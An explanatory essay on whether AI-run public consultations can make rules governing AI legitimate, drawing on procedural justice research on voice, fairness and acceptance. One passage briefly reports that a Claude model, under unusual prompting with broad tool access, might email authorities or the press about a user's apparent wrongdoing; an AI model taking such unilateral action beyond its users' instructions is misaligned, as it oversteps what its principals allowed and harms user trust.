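# Whether AI-run consultations can make the rules governing AI legitimate

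## What is an AI-run consultation, and what would it mean for one to make rules legitimate?

In a public consultation, a government, company or other body asks people for their views before it settles a rule or policy. In many consultations, the organiser publishes a proposal with a list of questions, and anyone may reply in writing. Others bring people together to talk. A citizens' assembly, for instance, gathers residents, usually chosen by lot, to hear evidence and agree on recommendations.

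Both forms are hard to run with large numbers of people. The British government runs around 600 written consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, and civil servants spend hundreds of thousands of hours analysing the responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025), a report by the Incubator for AI, the government team that builds AI tools for this work. Assemblies typically have 50 to 200 people, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026). They stay small because they need trained facilitators, a venue and money to compensate participants.

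In an AI-run consultation, AI does one or more of the main tasks of gathering public views: interviewing, moderating, summarising, aggregating or drafting. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of this work. Governments already use such tools, and AI companies use them to ask people about AI. This saves a lot of time. But organisers also consult people to give a rule some standing with those who will live under it, and it is less obvious that AI can help with that.

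### The work inside a consultation

| Task | What it involves | What it can sway |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Choosing and inviting participants | Whose views enter at all |
| Interviewing | Questioning one person and following up the answers | Which thoughts people get to develop |
| Moderating | Inviting people to speak, keeping order, holding to the subject | Who talks, and for how long |
| Summarising | Reducing many contributions to a short account | What the decision-maker reads |
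| Aggregating | Combining individual views into a group result | How much each view counts |
| Drafting | Writing the recommendation or the rule | The exact wording |

A consultation is not AI-run if software only picks the participants, because the software does not deal with what they think. The work can also be divided more finely. *Agora* (2026), a paper on a tool for practising consensus-finding, notes that McKinney counted eleven possible uses of AI in a citizens' assembly, from helping with the agenda to writing consensus statements.

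Mistakes in moderation are the hardest to undo, because the conversation has already moved on. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a platform that uses AI to produce live transcripts, estimate how toxic or relevant a contribution is, and track which arguments have been discussed most. Its designers require human involvement in most AI interventions in a live discussion. That safeguard takes a lot of human labor at the scale Enríquez and colleagues have in mind, with tens of thousands of people taking part at once.

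An AI interviewer is a language model with written instructions and a plan of topics. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, describes three stages for its own tool. First, the model turns a research goal into questions and a conversation plan, which human researchers edit. It then talks with each person for 10 to 15 minutes, following the plan but adapting to the answers. Finally, a researcher works with the model to draw findings and quotations from the transcripts, and a separate AI tool measures how common each theme is. Anthropic tried this on 1,250 professionals. In December 2025 it invited Claude users in general to take part, and people in 159 countries responded, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

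An AI interviewer's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions and the underlying model. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) studied 571 people in Germany, using a model that asked about migration by voice or typed chat. They instructed it to stay neutral, listen actively and ask follow-up questions that did not steer the answer. When they tried a newer model shortly before the study began, it strayed off topic and asked so many follow-ups that the interviews ran far too long, so they kept the older one. In an early test of the voice version, some people felt that the interviewer cut in while they were still thinking. Despite these problems, the method can draw out the reasoning behind an opinion. Two people may tick the same box against immigration, one after a long search for a flat and the other out of unexamined family habit, and a questionnaire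 would record them as identical.

AI can also summarise thousands of written replies without conversing with the people who wrote them. *Consult*, an official description from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes one such tool. A model labels each reply as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It lists the themes it finds in batches of replies, merges duplicates, and rewords the themes neutrally. In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". The officials in charge can add, edit or remove themes. The model then assigns the matching themes to each reply, and a dashboard shows how often each theme came up. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) evaluation* describes a similar design.

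A point that matches none of the listed themes is left out of the counts, however well its author argued it. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Traceable by Design*. Their system, which they ran on 4,322 submissions about the European Union's planned Digital Fairness Act, links each point it extracts to a word-for-word quotation so that readers can check it. An official still has to choose which method to use, and that choice shapes the evidence on which a government acts. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, reports that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle tried four ways of reading 63 United Nations texts with AI and found no technical criterion for choosing among them.

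A summariser can leave the weighing of views to people. The tool in MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), which planning officers in Greenwich tried on 3,000 public comments, gives no recommendations and no weighting. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built, goes further and takes on both aggregating and drafting. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain it as a simulated election:

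1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion.
2. One model writes a set of candidate group statements, for example 32 of them.
3. Another model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner.
5. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms in hand.

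In the experiments, people ranked some statements themselves, but only after an initial selection based on predictions of how they would vote. Tessler and colleagues warn that these predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. Those people would then have less influence on the selection without knowing it.

### What kind of rule is at stake

AI companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the text the "final authority" on its vision for the model. Carlsmith, who helped write it, says in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), speaking personally, that such a document matters more for creating and grading training data, and that it is more like a guide to raising the model than a law. Anthropic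 concedes in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude may not always live up to the text. Some parts of these documents also have more force than others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override.

A government strategy on AI sets priorities, such as what to fund and which laws to prepare. It guides officials, binds almost nobody else, and lapses easily when a new government takes office. A statute binds everyone it covers, and courts or regulators can punish those who break it.

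These differences affect how much a rule's legitimacy depends on consultation. An elected parliament passes a statute, so a consultation on the bill adds to whatever legitimacy the law already gets from elections. Nobody elected the people who write a company's document, so a consultation on it has no electoral legitimacy to add to. Users who dislike the document can move to a rival product, which weakens the comparison with a state, but the document also affects people who never chose the product, such as the victim of a crime that an assistant might have reported.

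### One clause, two consultations

In an invented example, an AI company must decide whether its assistant should report a user it suspects of a crime. A similar question arose in 2025, when Anthropic faced a backlash over a Claude model that might contact the authorities or the press about a user's apparent wrongdoing. After the backlash began, one of its researchers reworded an earlier post to say that the model, given unusual prompting and unlimited access to tools, would try to email a warning if it saw something as bad as a drug being marketed on faked data. The researcher added that this was not possible in normal use, but critics remained unconvinced, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior*.

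The invented company consults 1,000 people. In one version, human facilitators seat them at 100 tables of ten, guide the discussion and take notes, and a human team merges the notes and writes a clause. In the other, an AI interviewer talks to each person and an AI moderator runs the tables. A system like the Habermas Machine then looks for common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and then among the clusters. Tessler and colleagues outline this three-stage scheme for a town consulting 1,000 residents.

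Both versions end in the same clause, under which the assistant does not report a user's suspected crime unless it has strong evidence that someone's life is in immediate danger. In both, 400 of the 1,000 people wanted something else, some far more reporting and some none. Since the wording and the number of disappointed people are the same, any difference in acceptance between the two versions has to come from the process.

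### Two senses of legitimacy

Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 say in a survey that the company has the right to set this rule and that users should respect it. That figure measures perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a rule or its maker has the right to be followed. Researchers look for it in surveys and in behaviour. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in roughly this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). He considered a regime legitimate when the people under it had a certain faith in it, whether from tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in its legality. He thought this faith made a social order more stable than self-interest or habit could.

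A rule or its maker has normative legitimacy if it has that right, whatever people believe. The 800 answers do not settle whether it does, and philosophers disagree about what would. John Rawls asked what could justify the use of coercive power. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Some theorists look only at how a decision was made, while others also look at its content. A legitimate rule can still be unjust. On Philip Pettit's account, a state can impose a social order in an appropriate way and still fail to make that order just.

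David Beetham's position lies between the two senses. He thinks a power relationship is legitimate when people's own beliefs can justify it, and that believing in it is not enough. If the company had secretly thrown away half the transcripts, the 800 might still approve of the clause, but only because they did not know the process had failed their own standards.

### The worry as an argument

The worry about AI-run consultations concerns perceived legitimacy, and it comes down to two premises and a conclusion.

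1. People accept rules partly because the procedure that produced them seemed fair.
2. People think a procedure less fair when a machine runs it.
3. So the same clause wins less acceptance when a machine runs the consultation.

The first premise, which Enríquez and colleagues treat as an established finding, is that people accept even unfavourable outcomes more willingly when they believe the process was fair and inclusive. A correlation between accepting an outcome and believing the process was fair would not show this, because people who like a result tend to think well of how it came about. Testing premise 1 requires studies that hold the result fixed, vary the procedure, especially whether people have a say, and then measure how willingly people in the position of the disappointed 400 accept the result.

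Testing premise 2 requires comparing a machine and a person doing the same job. An experimenter can show everyone the same transcript and change only what they are told about who ran the discussion. This isolates their attitude to machines, but it may not predict the judgement of someone who has just spent an hour talking to one, so the premise also needs evidence from participants. The early evidence is mixed. Tessler and colleagues point out that people sometimes resist the output of algorithms that outperform humans, yet participants in the Habermas Machine experiments thought its statements were more impartial than those of human mediators. In the German study, people who finished the AI interview rated it at least as highly as a standard survey. This is encouraging, but the comparison is with a survey rather than a human interviewer, and it leaves out people who dropped out.

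The two types of evidence also apply to different people. The 1,000 participants know what the process was like. Everyone else who uses the assistant, perhaps millions of people, will know at most that AI ran it, so they would have to judge the process almost entirely by that label.

Even if both premises are true, the size of the loss in acceptance is unknown. Suppose machine facilitation lowers the average fairness rating by half a point on a seven-point scale, and each point of fairness raises the share of people who accept the clause by six percentage points. The loss is then 0.5 × 6 = 3 percentage points, or 30 people in 1,000. These figures are made up, but they show how two real effects can combine into a small one, so the conclusion needs a direct test that measures acceptance. The conclusion also holds only if nothing else about the machine offsets the loss. For example, an AI interviewer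 can give each of the 1,000 people 15 minutes of undivided attention, which a facilitator with ten people at the table cannot.

The argument compares AI with human facilitators, but few organisers could afford human interviewers for tens of thousands of people. Their real alternative may be a web form or no consultation at all. Even if all three lines of the argument are true, an AI-run consultation could still win more acceptance for the clause than anything else the company would have paid for.

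## Why does having a say make people accept decisions they dislike?

In the early 1970s, John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, ran the first systematic tests of whether a procedure changes how people respond to a decision. They used mock trials to compare adversary trials, in which each side's lawyer gathers and presents its evidence, with inquisitorial trials, in which a judge or court investigator does most of that work. Their 1975 book, *Procedural Justice*, gave its name to the study of how fair people think a process is, as distinct from how fair they think its result is.

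### The mock trials

In one of the book's experiments, described in *Book Review* (Diamond and Zeisel, 1977), participants faced a made-up charge of illegal business espionage. Some had reason to think they were guilty, some had reason to think they were innocent, and some had no information either way. Each went through an adversary or an inquisitorial trial that ended in a verdict of guilty or not guilty. Both participants and observers favoured the adversary trial.

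Thibaut and Walker then tried to find out which features of the adversary trial people liked. An adversary trial has two lawyers instead of one, each lawyer sides with the client rather than the court, and the client chooses the lawyer. Each of these features raised participants' satisfaction by about the same amount, but only the second lawyer affected observers' satisfaction. People who live under a rule but took no part in the consultation may likewise give the organiser no credit for features that participants value.

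A good procedure also seems to improve people's opinion of the result. Walker, Lind and Thibaut reported in 1979 that people were more likely to think an outcome fair if they had first decided that the procedure was fair, according to *Larry Walker* (2011), a tribute to Walker. That pattern could just mean that some people are easier to please than others. *Procedure and outcome effects on reactions to adjudicated resolution of conflicts* (1980) describes an experiment that addresses this problem by controlling both the type of trial and the verdict. The researchers led 111 male undergraduates to believe that they were charged with wrongdoing they knew they hadn't committed. The students thought the verdict fairer, more satisfying, more accurate and less biased after an adversary trial than after the other type.

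Diamond and Zeisel doubted that such experiments could rank real legal systems. European trials also have lawyers on both sides, and they thought the laboratory's inquisitorial judge was sometimes a parody. They also doubted that college students could stand in for the public. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, thinks later research has answered most doubts that the effect exists outside the laboratory, since researchers have found it in dozens of legal, social and organisational settings in North America, Europe and Asia. The complaint about exaggerated contrasts is still partly valid, because an experiment that compares a very good procedure with a very bad one can show that procedure matters but will overstate how much it matters between two ordinary ones.

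### Control over the evidence and control over the decision

Thibaut and Walker explained their results by asking who controls what. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, define process control as how far people can present evidence on their own behalf before the decision. Decision control is whether they have any say in the decision itself. MacCoun uses the two kinds of control to sort the usual ways of settling a dispute:

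| Procedure | Who controls the evidence and arguments | Who controls the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The disputants | The disputants |
| Mediation | The disputants, together with a third party | The disputants |
| Adversary trial | The disputants | A third party |
| Autocratic procedure | A third party | A third party |

Most public consultations are like the adversary trial in that the organiser keeps the decision and offers people some process control. In the invented example, the company alone decides whether its assistant reports suspected crimes, and the 1,000 participants can influence only what the company hears before deciding. A participant loses some process control if an AI interviewer cuts them off, or if their argument fits none of the themes that a summariser counts.

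People in different countries may disagree about who should decide and still want the chance to make their case. In *Procedure*, LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976) gave an assault case to 128 students in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and 128 in Hamburg. Most played a disputant, and the law students played a third party. They considered twelve procedures for resolving the case, from bargaining to rule by an autocratic judge, and half of them rated how much they would like to use each one. The Americans generally preferred to have a third party decide. The Germans disliked that, even those playing the third party. Both groups preferred procedures that gave more opportunity to present evidence.

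LaTour and colleagues expected participants to see control over the presentation of evidence as separate from control over the decision, but their ratings of the two were correlated. The researchers blamed their own wording, because "control over the process" may have suggested the formalities of a hearing rather than its content. The result that held up in both cities concerned the opportunity to speak, which is closer to what researchers now call voice. The voice effect is the finding that people who have this opportunity judge a procedure, and often its result, to be fairer.

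Thibaut and Walker's explanation, known as the instrumental account, is that people value having a say because it may get them a better result. Someone who has to leave a decision to a judge can still improve their odds by presenting a good case.

### Speaking when it is too late

If people valued having a say only because it might change the decision, they would not value it once the decision was final. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, tested this with 179 undergraduates, who had to draw up class schedules and meet a performance goal. One group could give their opinions before the experimenter set the goal. A second group could comment only after being told the goal, when their comments could no longer change it. The rest had no say.

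The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards rated it less fair, but still fairer than the students who had no say. The effect of timing fits the instrumental account, but students also thought it fairer to be heard when their opinions could not affect the goal. Some may have hoped the goal could still change, but the researchers had asked how much control the students felt they had, and this explained only part of the benefit of voice.

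Later work separates having the opportunity to speak from using it. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, having the opportunity predicted how fair people thought the procedure was, but using it did not. If this holds for large consultations, an open invitation could earn some goodwill even from people who ignore it. *Self Appraisal ‘Voice’ and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) covers two studies in which people appraised their own written assignments and were given different promises about how much their appraisals would count. People who felt that others appreciated their input tended to think the process was fairer. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that how the organiser receives people's views matters as well as what it does with them.

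These were small matters, and it is easy to be gracious about a target for class schedules. But evidence from real disputes points the same way. In the 1980s New Jersey required car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to go to arbitration, a simple hearing whose result was not binding. Officials hoped to save court time, but the share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, so the number of hearings went up. MacCoun reports that in surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or keeping costs down. These ratings alone are weak evidence, because people may not like to admit how much they want to win. But MacCoun also points to the shift towards hearings, which offered a chance to tell their side that private settlement did not.

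### Voice as a sign of standing

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a different explanation, the relational account. People depend on groups, and the way an authority treats them shows them where they stand. Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) say that people in a dispute care about what their treatment implies for their identity. In this account, a chance to speak can matter even when it is too late to change the decision, because it shows that the authority considers the speaker worth hearing.

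The relational account implies that voice should matter more when people care about the group. MacCoun lists studies in which fair procedures had stronger effects on people who identified strongly with the group, had a strong need to belong, or were dealing with an authority from their own group, although some evidence contradicts the last finding. A wish for a better result would not explain why belonging matters.

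That may be a problem for AI companies, because a chatbot's users in 159 countries have much less of a shared identity than a town's residents, whose council can affirm or insult theirs. The users may not care what standing the company thinks they have. A consultation would then have to rely more on their belief that they can influence the outcome, so the company would have to be visibly willing to change its rule.

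The two accounts are compatible, and Tyler and colleagues say that research supports both. Lind, Kanfer and Earley found signs of both in a single experiment. It is harder to determine how much each contributes to the value of having a say. This matters for an AI-run consultation because a machine may be much better at providing one source of that value than the other.

### Do people value procedure only because it corrects mistakes?

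Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) studied this question in hiring, where AI already makes decisions about people. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, they showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems each and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. This was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features to estimate how much each one affects the choice.

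The systems differed in six ways. The AI could decide alone, screen applicants before a human decided among those who passed, or make suggestions to a human who decided. The AI wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The other four differences were whether the system offered a meaningful explanation, a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out), a human review after a rejection (an appeal), and an independent audit for bias.

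The researchers varied the error rate separately from everything else, so they could test a prediction of the instrumental account, in which applicants want an appeal only because it might reverse a mistake. If that is right, applicants should want an appeal more at a 30% error rate than at 10%, because there are three times as many wrongful rejections to overturn. If they want it as a mark of fair treatment, they need not want it more at the higher rate.

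| Change to the system | Rise in the probability of choosing it, in percentage points | Change in that effect as errors go from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a human to the decision | 27.2 | −4.6 |
| Adding an appeal | 15.6 | +0.1 |
| Adding an opt-out | 12.9 | +0.5 |
| Adding an explanation | 12.8 | +1.0 |
| Adding a bias audit | 6.8 | +1.2 |
| Cutting errors from 30% to 10% | 28.5 | |

The value of an appeal barely changed as errors rose. Before looking at the data, Wang and colleagues had committed to treating any change within ±5 points as negligible. The 90% confidence interval for the change in the appeal's value ran from −2.0 to +2.2 points, well inside that range. The opt-out and the audit also passed this test. Human involvement did not, but its value fell slightly as errors rose, whereas a wish for correction would have made it rise. The fall also depended on the statistical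 model, so it is weak evidence.

The result counts against the simplest version of the instrumental account, in which people value a procedure in proportion to the mistakes it might fix, but a subtler version is still possible. Applicants might expect a system that often makes mistakes to have a poor appeals process too, which could cancel out the added value of being able to appeal. Others might take the existence of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They also note that a 10% error rate still leaves mistakes to correct, and that appealing in the experiment took none of the time and effort that a real appeal does.

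The 27-point preference for human involvement doesn't apply directly to consultations, because the alternative in the hiring experiment was an AI that made the final decision about the respondent's own application. In most AI-run consultations, the AI gathers and sorts views and people make the decision. This is closer to the arrangement the job seekers liked best, in which the AI suggests and a human decides. The finding about appeals may apply better. Participants who can read and correct an AI's summary of their views have something similar to an appeal, and might value it even if the summary is usually right.

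The job seekers also rated whether an employer that uses AI in hiring has the right to decide this way, which is close to a measure of perceived legitimacy. The average rating was 2.85 on a five-point scale. Their intention to apply to such employers averaged 3.24, and 7.8% doubted the employer's right but meant to apply anyway. An AI company should therefore be careful about treating continued use of its product as evidence that people accept its rules.

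### Which parts of a fair procedure could a machine supply?

Researchers have drawn up lists of what makes a procedure seem fair. Gerald Leventhal's, from 1980, has six criteria:

- **Consistency:** the procedure treats people alike, and does so over time.
- **Bias suppression:** the decision-maker sets aside self-interest and prejudice.
- **Accuracy:** the decision rests on good information.
- **Correctability:** there is a way to reverse mistakes.
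- **Representativeness:** the procedure takes account of the concerns of those affected.
- **Ethicality:** it fits people's moral standards.

Matta and Frank (2024) include voice and several of these in their own rules for fair decision-making. Tyler stresses four elements: voice, neutrality, respect, and trustworthy motives in the authority. Neutrality overlaps with Leventhal's consistency and bias suppression, while respect and trustworthy motives are more about the relationship between people and the authority.

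These lists were made for human authorities, so applying them to a machine takes some guesswork. How a criterion applies often depends on why people value it.

| Criterion | Could a machine supply it if people want a better result? | Could a machine supply it if people want recognition? |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Yes, if what people say reaches the decision-maker | Only if people feel that the organiser is listening through it |
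| Neutrality | Yes, if the model treats different groups equally well | Partly, since equal treatment can still feel impersonal |
| Accuracy | Yes, and people can check it against transcripts | Partly, since a careful summary shows some regard for the speaker |
| Correctability | Yes, if participants can amend the record | Yes, especially if a person responds to the correction |
| Representativeness | Yes, since it can interview far more people | Partly, if groups can see their concerns in the result |
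| Respect | Helpful mainly if it encourages people to say more | It can be polite, but may not convey standing |
| Trustworthy motives and ethicality | These depend on the organiser | These depend on the organiser |

The instrumental account holds that people value having a say because it can influence the decision. AI-run consultations do rather well by this standard. An organisation that could read only 500 comments can now have software process 50,000, so each person's argument is more likely to be included in the analysis. Decision-makers may still ignore that analysis, but they could also ignore one written by a human facilitator.

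Respect is difficult to convey through a chatbot. When a human official listens for an hour, participants can see that the official has given up that time. A chatbot can be courteous to any number of people with almost no effort, so they can infer little from its courtesy about what the company thinks of them. But a company that designs a good interview, publishes what people said and has its staff answer the main objections has made an effort that people can recognise, even if none of its staff conducted the interviews. Experiments on whether people can feel heard by AI could test which matters more to participants, the listener's time or the company's effort.

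A little control might also make people more willing to accept a result. Wang and colleagues cite Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), who found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecast by much. Letting participants edit an AI's account of their views may have a similar effect, although opinions are much more personal than forecasts.

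### Judging an authority that people cannot see into

Fairness heuristic theory explains how people form these judgements. Lind, Kees van den Bos and others developed it from a dilemma that also underlies the relational account. People benefit from cooperating with an authority, but doing so allows it to exploit them. They usually cannot observe its motives, so as a shortcut they judge its trustworthiness by whether it let them speak and treated them politely. If the procedure seems fair, they trust the authority and accept its decisions without working out each time whether they are getting a good deal.

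In a review of workplace research, Cropanzano and colleagues (2001) treat the theory as explaining how people come to see something as fair, and the instrumental and relational accounts as explaining why they care. A person could therefore use the shortcut to protect either their interests or their standing.

If the theory is right, people should rely on the procedure most when they have no better information. Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind (1998) told some participants whether an authority was trustworthy and told others nothing about it. Having a say improved people's reactions to the outcome much more among those who had been told nothing.

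Few people can judge the motives of a company that trains AI models or understand how a clause affects a model's behaviour, so a consultation should strongly influence their judgement. But people who have already made up their minds about the company will learn little from its consultation. According to the theory, people also form a judgement early and then interpret later events in its light. If the first thing someone learns is that a machine will conduct the interview, that could affect how they interpret everything that follows, for better or worse.

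### How much difference does a fair procedure make?

The available summaries mostly measure the perceived fairness of the whole procedure, so they do not isolate the effect of having a say. Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001) combined 183 studies and found that people's judgements of different kinds of fairness were moderately to highly related, but each still helped to explain their reactions. MacCoun cites another meta-analysis, by Hauenstein and colleagues, that found a correlation of 0.64 between judgements of procedure and judgements of outcome. The two therefore share about two-fifths of their variation (0.64 squared is about 0.41) and are clearly distinct.

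Some field studies measure acceptance itself. Lind and colleagues studied people whose lawsuits had gone to non-binding arbitration in American federal courts, and who could accept the award or demand a trial. Their decision was more closely related to how fair they thought the process was than to the size of the award. With other measured factors held equal, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived fairness went with a rise of 0.47 standard deviations in acceptance, compared with 0.20 for the size of the award. This is some of the best evidence for the first premise of the worry about AI-run consultations, because the litigants had real money at stake and could refuse the award.

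The effect on compliance may be much smaller than the effect on acceptance. Tyler and Huo surveyed Californians about their encounters with police and courts. Acceptance of the outcome had a coefficient of 0.46 with trust in the authority's motives, 0.32 with fair treatment and 0.09 with the fairness of the outcome. For compliance, the coefficients were 0.12, 0.06 and 0.07. Tyler and Huo point out that people may comply because they fear punishment. In the invented example, users cannot disobey the clause because it governs what the assistant does. The company's stake in the consultation is therefore closer to acceptance than to compliance, and procedure seems to matter more for acceptance.

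Researchers also disagree about the direction of causation. Tyler argues that a fair procedure makes an authority seem legitimate, and that people then accept its decisions. James Gibson argued that people who already think an institution legitimate see its procedures as fair. In an American survey from 1987, Gibson found correlations of 0.42 between perceived fairness and legitimacy, 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance, and only 0.05 between fairness and acceptance. The last was not statistically significant. Tyler and Rasinski replied that their theory predicted this result. If fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, the expected correlation between them is 0.42 × 0.15, or about 0.06.

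The arithmetic is right, but the survey fits both theories equally well. If legitimacy comes first and separately causes both perceived fairness and acceptance, the expected correlation is also 0.42 × 0.15. MacCoun thinks that the influence probably runs in both directions and that Tyler's later evidence supports the path from fairness to legitimacy. Experiments are more useful because the researcher decides which procedure people get. In simulations of taxpaying and of professionals' reactions to malpractice verdicts, changing the procedure changed people's stated intention to comply, though an intention is easier to keep in a simulation than when keeping it costs money.

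## When does consulting people fail to win acceptance?

Organisers can't directly make people think a procedure is fair; they can only change it and hope that people notice and care. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, argue that researchers have rarely tested whether such changes work. In 2009 they surveyed 500 articles on procedural fairness and found only 52 with experiments that changed the procedure. Only three of those measured acceptance of the decision.

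### How much does getting your way matter?

Esaiasson and colleagues ran 28 experiments in Sweden, most of them using invented scenarios. Participants said, for example, whether they wanted to ban religious symbols in local schools. They then read that experts, politicians or voters had decided for or against a ban, and rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

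In nine experiments, researchers gave school classes about $290 each to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. After pupils discussed the options, each class decided by a randomly assigned procedure. This let the researchers compare the effect of the procedure with that of outcome favourability, which is how closely a decision matches what a person wanted.

The table gives five of the results as fractions of the full rating scale, so 0.10 is a tenth of the distance from the lowest rating to the highest.

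| Change in procedure | Effect on perceived fairness | Effect on acceptance | Effect of getting the preferred outcome on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters decide instead of experts (312 adults) | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Pupils have a discussion before an expert decides (118 pupils) | 0.17 | 0.02* | 0.18 |
| Pupils have a discussion before a class vote (96 pupils) | −0.04* | 0.01* | 0.36 |
| Organiser respects the vote instead of forcing a second one (210 pupils) | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
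| Voters decide instead of politicians (1,001 adults) | 0.12 | 0.02* | 0.42 |

*Not statistically significant.

The second row is closest to a consultation, because the pupils could speak but someone else decided. Having a say made the process seem fairer, consistent with the voice effect, but hardly changed acceptance. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect on acceptance is about −0.07 to +0.10, so a modest benefit is still possible.

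Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome's effect on acceptance as about twice the procedure's, but most of their estimates show a much larger gap. Across the 27 main experiments, the median effect was 0.34 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure, and only seven of the procedural effects were statistically significant. The experiments come from 12 rounds of data collection, so they are not 27 independent tests, and most participants were teenagers. But the gap was just as wide in a random sample of Swedish adults who were asked about a live controversy, a local ban on begging.

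The procedure has so little effect because it has to change perceived fairness first, and acceptance through that. In the first row, letting voters decide raised perceived fairness by 0.29, and each unit of perceived fairness went with 0.38 units of acceptance. Multiplying the two gives only 0.11. The outcome affects acceptance directly, and it also affects perceived fairness. In 25 of the 27 experiments, people who got what they wanted thought the procedure was fairer.

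Other researchers have also found that the outcome matters most. Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two survey experiments in which people accepted a decision much more readily when it went their way, while having influence over it generally made no difference. For *Matter of Life or Death* (2020), Christensen, Himmelroos and Setälä asked 1,243 Finns about a parliamentary decision on euthanasia. They found that the outcome mattered most, but that involving experts and citizens also helped.

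### What defenders of procedure can reply

No organiser can give everyone the outcome they want, so even a small increase in acceptance among the 400 disappointed people in the invented example could be worthwhile, especially if it costs little.

The type of procedure may matter too. Jensen (2023) reports two linked survey experiments on the European Union's pesticide rules, with a representative sample of adults in six member states. *Do governance reforms affect public acceptance* (2022), a summary from ACES, a European studies centre in Amsterdam, reports that people were more willing to accept an unwelcome decision on the weedkiller glyphosate if it came from a procedure they supported. This is encouraging, but the decision was hypothetical and people had already endorsed the procedure, so some may have said they would accept the decision to seem consistent.

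Defenders also point to the breadth of their evidence, as a University of Chicago Urban Labs memo does by quoting MacCoun. But much of that evidence concerns decisions about one person, such as a court award. Esaiasson and colleagues cite Leung, Tong and Lind's suggestion that procedure matters less for policies that affect many people at once. A clause in an AI company's document is such a policy, so the Swedish results are probably a better guide to it than the results from American litigants in arbitration.

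Fair procedures may also build trust slowly. Esaiasson and colleagues accept that a procedure could do little for one decision and still help an authority over many years. Each of their experiments covered a single decision, so none tested this.

### When having a say makes things worse

In the late 1970s Robert Folger and colleagues found the frustration effect, in which people who have a say and then get a bad result can be angrier than people who had no say. Folger's 1975 dissertation examined how voice and improving results together affect people's experience of unfair treatment (curriculum vitae, Folger 2025). In the experiments that followed, someone else divided the pay for a task unequally, and some participants could first say how they thought it should be split.

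Having a say usually helped, but it could lose its benefit, or even backfire, when participants learned that a peer also thought the division was unfair. One explanation is that being asked raises people's hopes. If the result is still bad, they can attribute it to an honest difference of opinion, but this is harder to believe when others agree that the result is unfair, when the person who asked for their views profits from ignoring them, or when they have been ignored before.

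The frustration effect seems to be an exception. *Elaborating Procedural Fairness* (Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues, 1996) reviewed conflicting findings that had cast doubt on the role of voice. *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support* (Magalhães and Abril) reports that the more common pattern is for people to care less about the outcome when the procedure is fairer. Neither pattern appeared in the Swedish experiments, where a better procedure had about the same effect on winners as on losers.

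A fair procedure can also hurt losers by leading them to blame themselves. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues, in *High Procedural Fairness Heightens the Effect of Outcome Favorability on Self-Evaluations*, found that people use the fairness of a procedure to judge how responsible they are for their results. An employee who is passed over for promotion can blame the process if it was rigged, but may conclude that they weren't good enough if it was fair. This probably matters less in a consultation, where losing is weak evidence about a person's ability.

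An AI company could easily meet the conditions for frustration, because it has a commercial interest in its own rules and its users can quickly find others online who share their complaints.

### Consultations that cannot change anything

A sham consultation invites views that cannot affect the decision. Stacy Ulbig found in 2008 that people who have a say but see no sign that it has influence can be less satisfied than people with no say. In a follow-up, *Voice is Sometimes Enough*, Ulbig restates this finding but argues that it depends on descriptive representation, or how closely officials resemble the people they serve.

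This seems to conflict with Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment, in which students valued commenting on a goal that was already final. One difference is that those students knew the goal before they commented, so they had less reason to feel tricked. Participants in a sham consultation believe they might change something, and may later find out they never could. If this explains the conflicting results, an organiser that has already decided would do better to say so and ask for comments anyway than to pretend the question is open.

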